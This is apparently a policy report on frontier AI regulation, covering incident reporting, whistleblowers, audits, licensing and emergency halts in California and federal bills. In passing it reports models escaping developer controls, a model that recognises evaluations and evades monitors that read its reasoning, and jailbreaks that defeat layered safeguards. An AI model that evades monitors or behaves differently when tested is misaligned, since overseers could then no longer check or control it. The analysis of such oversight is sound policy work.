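LawAI wants California to replace most of its harm thresholds with events that a developer can observe. Developers would have to report a model that escaped their controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also have to report the theft of unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones and those still in training. Cal OES could demand records and testimony and warn other developers about a shared weakness. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach.

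According to Schwab and colleagues, LawAI would also make developers report near misses, a requirement that Gomez and colleagues found absent from both the Californian and the EU rules. Gomez and colleagues also found that neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Ten minor intrusions by the same model could reveal more about the danger than a single large one.

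Broader reporting duties could produce more reports than a small state office can read, because agents take many odd actions in testing. Companies might also look less hard for incidents that they would then have to report. To counter this, LawAI proposes requiring reasonable detection procedures. For the EU, it also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Pilots and airlines report more of their mistakes when doing so does not lead to punishment. However, full protection would be hard to defend if a developer had been reckless.

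California has started to revise its law. In September, Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reported that the governor had told agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he vetoed in 2024. In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom asked for a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in. In November, the state took what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". By December, Newsom was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026).

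### Whistleblowers and dangers that are legal

A company decides what to write in its framework and how hard to look for incidents. Its employees may know what it left out, but they risk their jobs, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they tell anyone.

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. That works well for fraud, which is always illegal, but less well for AI, which has few safety rules to break. For example, a researcher might find that a new model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, and managers might still release the model because they decide its benefits outweigh the danger. The July FRONTIER Act might allow this. If so, a researcher who warned the government would be reporting a lawful decision, and a law that covers only violations would not protect them.

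The June federal draft had this defect. Bullock adds that the draft's protection was largely redundant, since California and other states already protect employees who report violations of federal law. In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation.

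Bullock's preferred model is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would protect employees of AI companies who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Employees could not sign away these rights in an employment contract.

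California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial" danger because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed the same danger while improving a model's programming skills might not qualify. Other employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, but it concerns violations of the law.

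Employees who qualify have strong rights. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. California's SB 53 already required this channel before Illinois acted, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement on California.

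Companies have good reasons to worry about confidentiality. A report of a dangerous capability may explain how to elicit it, and a report of weak security shows thieves which weaknesses to exploit. Whether a danger is "substantial" is also a matter of judgment, so a company could find it hard to dismiss an employee who disclosed valuable secrets after an ordinary disagreement about research.

SB 53 deals with much of this by limiting who may receive a report. This part of the law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not those who go to a newspaper or a rival. Officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Companies may still fear that the government will leak the information, or that officials will use it against them for other reasons.

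### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

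The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

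Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a genuine safety concern and break a reasonable rule about confidential data in the same message. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge, and both OpenAI and the researchers have an interest in how people interpret the case.

Existing law might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. SB 53 protects staff like safety researchers, but METR, a private organization, is not among the permitted recipients of their reports. Grassley's bill is also designed for reports to the government rather than to outside evaluators. An employee could therefore be protected when reporting a danger to the Attorney General but lose their job for reporting it to the evaluator best able to understand it. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and hold them to the same secrecy rules as officials.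 Developers would probably resist, because they now decide what an evaluator may see.

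## Independent audits and government testing

A law could take that decision away from developers by requiring audits, in which someone outside a company checks its claims against its records, its systems and what its staff say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that published documents cannot replace audits, because many safety details have to stay confidential and only experts can interpret them. Many of the co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain business if the law required audits. The paper's argument still fits California's experience with published frameworks.

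### How an audit would work

Under Illinois's AISMA, a large developer hires its own auditor. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have narrowed the choice. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI.

The July FRONTIER Act provides for two examinations. Every large developer would hire an outsider once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, and the organization would report at least every six months. The company would choose the examiner in both cases. Trahan's November revision would have the government assign verifiers and would guarantee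 their access. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

Auditors need access to the companies they examine. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives entitles a verifier to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and requires it to list any limits on its access in its report. The yearly compliance auditor gets similar access, but the company may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare what two engineers said a week apart.

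Access is also of little use if the company kept no records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The July bill makes companies and verifiers keep the materials behind each assessment for five years, but its audit provisions do not specify what a company must record while it trains and tests a model.

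The auditor also needs a standard to apply. AISMA refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which Bullock considers too vague to guarantee a working system, and the act gives Illinois no explicit power to add detail. The FRONTIER Act would have each verifier propose its own benchmarks when applying for a licence, then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An engineer can measure how often a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but weighing that against the model's value to medicine is a political judgement on which two honest verifiers could disagree.

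The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. If officials thought the company had blacked out too much, the Under Secretary could review the redactions.

After a bad report, the company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order the company to stop.

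Most bad findings would be less dramatic, and the bill is weaker at dealing with them. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but does not list ignoring a verifier's advice as an offence. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap. But Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute.

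| Law or bill | Who examines the company | Who chooses the examiner | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISMA (Illinois) | Private auditor | The company | Generally accepted auditing standards |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed verifier | The company | Adequate precautions, under rules from CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private auditor, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers | The company | The company's own framework; for verifiers, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk |
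| FRONTIER Act (November) | Licensed verifier | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The government | Standards set by the government |

### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Bullock expects AISMA to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The companies that signed the September accord will also choose and pay their own auditors.

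Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a bad report would end the contract, honesty costs the auditor $50 million. Let *q* be the chance that officials catch a false clean report and *L* what the auditor loses if they do. Leaving conscience aside, lying is a bad bet only if

*q* × *L* > $50 million.

If officials catch one false report in twenty, *L* must be more than $1 billion, and a small evaluation company does not have that much to lose. If they catch half, $100 million is enough. If the government assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor loses no money by reporting problems, so even a modest penalty should deter false reports.

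The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but those firms have not always been reliable. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. They say it is urgent to find ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company.

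The July FRONTIER Act adopts some of this. A developer and its yearly auditor may not have a financial stake in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. But those rules do not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

Fear of lawsuits might also keep auditors honest. Bullock thinks that under AISMA this fear would eventually be the only reason for a company not to hire a rubber-stamp auditor. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of it by barring lawsuits against licensed verifiers over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be justified, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few would enter the business without it. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower protection, only for auditors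 who follow established best practices.

The bill holds verifiers accountable through their licences instead of lawsuits. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But if there were only two or three verifiers, an official might hesitate to revoke a licence.

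### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat had long required its more polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

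They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for the new system, which made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other engineers measured a random sample of the same smokestacks and pipes again soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

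Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

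The trial shows that auditors respond to how they are hired, paid and checked, and this is not specific to India or to pollution. The researchers introduced their changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each one contributed. A law that copied only the central fund might improve auditors' honesty much less than the full package did.

Auditing frontier AI differs from auditing factory smoke in three ways. Engineers could measure a factory's emissions by putting a probe in its chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model would resist shutdown. Two competent evaluators can test the same model and disagree, so a conflicting second opinion does not prove that the first auditor lied. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while frontier AI has about five leading developers and a handful of qualified evaluators. Random assignment would keep pairing the same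 developers and evaluators, who would get to know each other well. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, which gave plants a reason to fear an honest report. An honest report that an AI company could safely ignore would probably change less.

The lesson applies best to audit questions that have a checkable answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, restricted access to its model weights or reported an incident on time. These are much like smokestack readings. Having the government assign auditors, as in the November revision, and rechecking their work by surprise should make them more honest about these questions.

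### Regulatory markets and protection from lawsuits

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would go further than licensing auditors. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write and enforce detailed rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would monitor the results and revoke the licences of regulators that failed. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to recruit technical experts and update their methods faster than a government agency could.

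The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea, and some of its supporters like that part most. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in the same release that private verifiers let oversight change as fast as the technology.

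Competition could also favour the laxest regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare regulators' records. It works badly for catastrophes, because a careless regulator and an excellent one could both go ten years without a disaster, and officials might not be able to tell them apart until one happened. Freedman's real-world accountability has the same problem, and the July bill's immunity clause weakens that accountability further.

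Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, while those that stayed out would face the ordinary risk of being sued. Ball prefers expert standards that can change quickly to rules that judges and juries work out one lawsuit at a time, often years after the event.

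The offer is attractive to developers, which is its strength and also its main danger. A certificate that blocks a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more than an auditor's usual fee, so certifiers would face heavy pressure to grant it. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid that certifier, but officials would have to notice the laxity before a disaster exposed it. People harmed by a criminal who used a certified model might also be unable to sue anyone who could pay. The trade is fair only if certified models are safer, and certifiers would need good tests to establish that.

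### Government evaluators inside companies

Government evaluators avoid the conflict of interest over fees because developers cannot hire or dismiss them. They can also use classified knowledge that private auditors lack. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that government evaluators could start sooner than private ones. The federal government already relies on private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services, because there are too many services for officials to examine. There are only roughly five frontier developers, so Khan sees much less need to build a private auditing industry from nothing. She accepts that a mixture of government and private evaluators might make sense as models and internal uses multiply.

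*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, instead favors private verifiers for their expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. It would have the Commerce Department set licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Government does have trouble hiring. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, but Khan expects a shortage of skilled staff more than of computing power, because AI companies pay so much better. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and many will want to do so again. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before such moves. Regardless of who employs them, evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to see problems as its staff do.

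Private verification also needs capable officials. They have to decide which verifiers are competent, notice when one becomes too friendly with the developers it checks, and revoke its licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill gives these jobs to an Under Secretary but establishes the office in a single line among the definitions. If the Commerce Department is too weak to test models itself, it would probably also be too weak to supervise private verifiers.

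Political independence is harder to secure. A president could press government evaluators to go easy on a friendly company or hard on an unfriendly one, and a private verifier with its own reputation might resist such pressure better. But private verifiers face some of the same pressure when the government assigns them and controls their licences. On balance, government evaluators are the better choice for the most dangerous capabilities, especially those that involve secrets, because there are few developers to test. Private auditors seem good enough for checking records and compliance, as long as the company does not choose them.

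### Whether today's tests can support a legal decision

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the whole organization. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. At level 3, auditors would take still less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

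Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they stop being true. Under a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to report it.

Even a test that works perfectly can miss rare failures. If evaluators run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If a company's agents then carry out a million similar tasks a day, they could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, evaluators would need about three million clean trials.

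This calculation assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may do better. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, and found that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

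A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so these results do not prove that test scores are wrong. But a clean score could mean that the model behaves well in general or only that it behaves well when it recognizes a test, and running more tests of the same kind won't show which. Evaluators can learn more by studying records of real use, which is another reason to guarantee them access to those records.

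METR had some of that access when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess, published on 20 October 2026, was that Anthropic was right. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

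The review suggests that audits can be useful, since an outsider with access found a weakness that readers of the public report could not see. It offers less support for certificates, because a favourable conclusion based on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. A regulator deciding whether Anthropic's precautions were adequate would also have received a best guess from evaluators who doubted their own methods.

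If evaluators watch a model break out of a sandbox, or find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, an official can act on that evidence and defend the action in court. A finding that a model is safe is much weaker evidence. Existing methods can therefore support laws that penalize proven failures, but Ball's certificates, and any other approval that depends on proof of safety, would need better methods.

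### OpenAI's framework and the missing methods

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework relies heavily on testing. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how close the companies were to recursive self-improvement. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would also evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In September, OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

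Khan's main criticism is that the blueprint relies on an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and on a pool of certified assessors, neither of which exists yet. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods together with the companies it will measure. Khan accepts that the companies have to contribute, because they have most of the expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. Otherwise, she argues, even a neutral law would in effect be the industry's own, because it would depend on the industry's benchmarks. She would also give CAISI a limited extension if it missed a deadline, rather than simply let the model go on sale.

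Supporters of audits can reply that methods and auditors will appear once the law creates a demand for them. Few people will spend years developing a test that no company has to take, and investors will not fund auditors without customers. OpenAI's blueprint includes grants for new assessment organizations and would add CAISI's duties in stages. In the statements that Trahan's office collected, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called federal third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity fast. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay now for research on the two highest assurance levels, and they want the leading developers to try early versions.

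A legal requirement for audits can attract people and money, but it is less certain to produce the science that audits need. Gujarat's requirement created an industry of pollution auditors, who reported false numbers even though they had good instruments. AI auditing lacks even the instruments, and a statutory deadline cannot guarantee that researchers will discover how to detect a deceptive model. If the market grows before the methods exist, auditors may sell unfounded reassurance.

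The FRONTIER Act's timetable allows for the shortage of verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to retain a verifier until at least a year after the first licensed verifier had room for a client. This is risky because the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. Congress could avoid that risk by having CAISI carry out the assessments until enough verifiers had licences. CAISI's reports would state which dangers it could not measure.

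## Approval before release and orders to stop

Finding out in an audit that a model can attack hospitals prevents harm only if someone can stop the model or make its developer fix it. Congress could give officials four powers to do that, from weakest to strongest: to order particular corrections, to halt a model in an emergency, to require every model to meet government standards, and to forbid any release without a licence.

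The choice between requiring officials to prove danger and requiring the company to prove safety matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. In that case, the company may release the model only if the burden of proof is on officials.

| Power | Who has to prove what | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Officials, that something specific is wrong | The company carries on as before |
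| Emergency halt | Officials, that the danger is serious and close | The model stays in use |
| Government standards | The company, that its model meets them | Nothing binds until officials write the standards; after that, it depends on the statute |
| Licence | The company, that it or its model deserves approval | The model stays unreleased, unless the law sets a deadline |

### Orders to correct and orders to halt

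A corrective order tells a company to take a specific step, such as rerunning a test it skipped or moving a model's weights to safer servers. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would let officials issue such orders. A mistaken order does limited damage, because the company can usually keep selling its model while it complies. But officials can't usefully order a repair that nobody knows how to make, such as stopping a model from deceiving its testers. The revision also lacks binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues note, so officials would have to argue each case without them.

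Emergency orders are for dangers too urgent to wait for a fix. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in a statement from her office that the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, but only if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

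The difference in wording could decide a case. If criminals used a model to shut down three hospitals for a week, a dozen people might die. That harm would be serious and immediate, but well below the July bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Both versions require the danger to be imminent, but a model can be harmless on a server until it is released, and if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can undo the release. Congress could address this by stating that a scheduled release makes a danger imminent.

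Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make an emergency halt harder to obtain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, took effect without a judge's involvement.

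Going to court is a defensible step and need not be slow, since a judge can grant a temporary order within hours. A hearing would also give the company a chance to respond, which Anthropic did not get in June. The earlier Great American AI Act had a similar step. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release.

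The problem with Anthropic's draft is that the government would have to prove a catastrophe is imminent. Evaluators who cannot rule one out usually cannot prove that either, so the company would win most doubtful cases.

An order to halt also works only if the company can obey it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

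Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a law can authorize a shutdown in one sentence while leaving open what evidence triggers it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Regular drills would test the procedure and reveal which hospitals and banks depend on a model and could be hurt by a sudden halt. In some emergencies officials would do better to slow a model down or disable one of its abilities than to shut it down.

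### Government standards and licences

Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. That puts the burden on companies, but as Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, the Secretary would have to act to block a model, so a reluctant Secretary could weaken the bill by doing nothing. For the first 18 months, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power.

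Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three current federal bills with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would evaluate it. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting by either private verifiers or CAISI to catch unsafe models.

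A deadline for review can weaken a licensing requirement. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI ran out of time. Khan concludes that such a rule "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so Congress could pass a strict law and then disable it by cutting the agency's budget. Without a deadline, the same cut would delay every new model, giving developers good reason to lobby for a larger agency. Drug companies faced similar delays, and since 1992 they have paid fees that fund faster reviews.

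Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed something between a test and a licence in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the programme would test for loss of control and for use as a weapon, and that some of the tests would be classified. A developer that deployed a covered model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

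The bill would require developers to take the tests but not to pass them. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, so it is closer to the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend than to a licence. According to the bill text from the U.S. Congress, the Energy Department would have to produce a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan would have to analyse the test results on scheming, self-replication and automated AI development, and recommend standards and licensing requirements. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, notes with approval that even nationalization is an option.

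The two senators' 2023 framework (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal) went further, calling for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. By September 2026, other senators also wanted the government to have the power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to include that power in a broader bill.

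### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

The best-known academic case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly after release. A fine may come too late to prevent harm, so they suggested that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They pointed to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But they thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only for the most dangerous activities. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing at the time.

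Drug regulation shows how much it matters whether a product can go on sale when the regulator does nothing. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale.

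The FDA can make these decisions because scientists agree on how to run a clinical trial, and because the pill a patient takes contains the same compound as the pill in the trial. But AI developers change their models every few weeks, and a new tool can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes need a new approval. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July bill would have given the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for substantial changes.

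Aircraft regulators also have known failure rates. A failure that would destroy an airliner has to be so unlikely that engineers commonly aim for fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish that by flying alone, since it would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts they have tested. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

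10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives an accurate combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and add a second model to monitor the answers, but one jailbreak might get past both, and attackers will look for one that does. Multiplying the two rates would then make the system look far safer than it is.

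Licensing can fail even with good tests. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and officials did not fully understand how the plane's flight-control software had changed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which required the power to stop its use after approval.

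Banking may be a better comparison for now than drug approval. A bank regulator licenses a company, checks its managers and controls, and can withdraw the licence. The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley was similar in that it made a licence depend on whether a company maintained programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting. A company licence gives less assurance than drug approval, but auditors can already check such programmes, so a regulator could grant or refuse a licence on evidence that would stand up in court.

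### One model under each bill

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, lets 500 of its engineers use it from 8 March, and plans to release it on 1 June. On 25 May, its testers give the model more time than in earlier tests and find that it can take over a water utility's control system without human help. Assume each bill is fully in force and covers the model.

| Bill | Who could stop the June release | If officials do nothing after 25 May | Internal use from 8 March |
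|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (November) | Commerce Department officials | The company may release the model | No approval needed |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The company may release the model, if it meets the standards | Government evaluators test the model first |
| MONITOR Act | The licensing regulator | The release waits, unless the company already has approval | No approval needed |
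| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody, if the company has taken part in testing | The company may release the model | No approval needed |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The company may release the model | No approval needed |

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have a week to learn of the discovery, decide what was wrong and order a correction, such as blocking requests that involve industrial controls. They could also block the model if it was dangerous enough. The law's effectiveness would depend heavily on how quickly they learned of the discovery.

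The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators at the company. They might miss the ability in March, as the company did, but in May they would probably hear about it the same day. The Secretary could block the release or, if the danger was immediate, issue an emergency order.

The MONITOR Act gives the strongest protection if the company is still waiting for approval. But if the regulator approved the model on 20 May, before the company's testers made their discovery, officials would have to act against a model they had just approved. A licensing law therefore needs to require companies to report new findings and to suspend approval automatically while officials review them.

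Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could find a dangerous ability in a model and describe it accurately in a report, but it would have no power to prevent the model's release. The report would be useful to Congress, though it might arrive after an attack.

Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have a good argument that the release was close. They would also have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was close, while the company's lawyers pointed to its filters and monitoring. Without a statute, the Commerce Department might use export controls again.

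### Use inside the company

By 25 May the engineers in this example had been using the model for 11 weeks. They might have had thousands of agents writing code, with access to the company's servers and passwords. One of those agents could attack an outside system, and a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse the model, without customers knowing anything about it.

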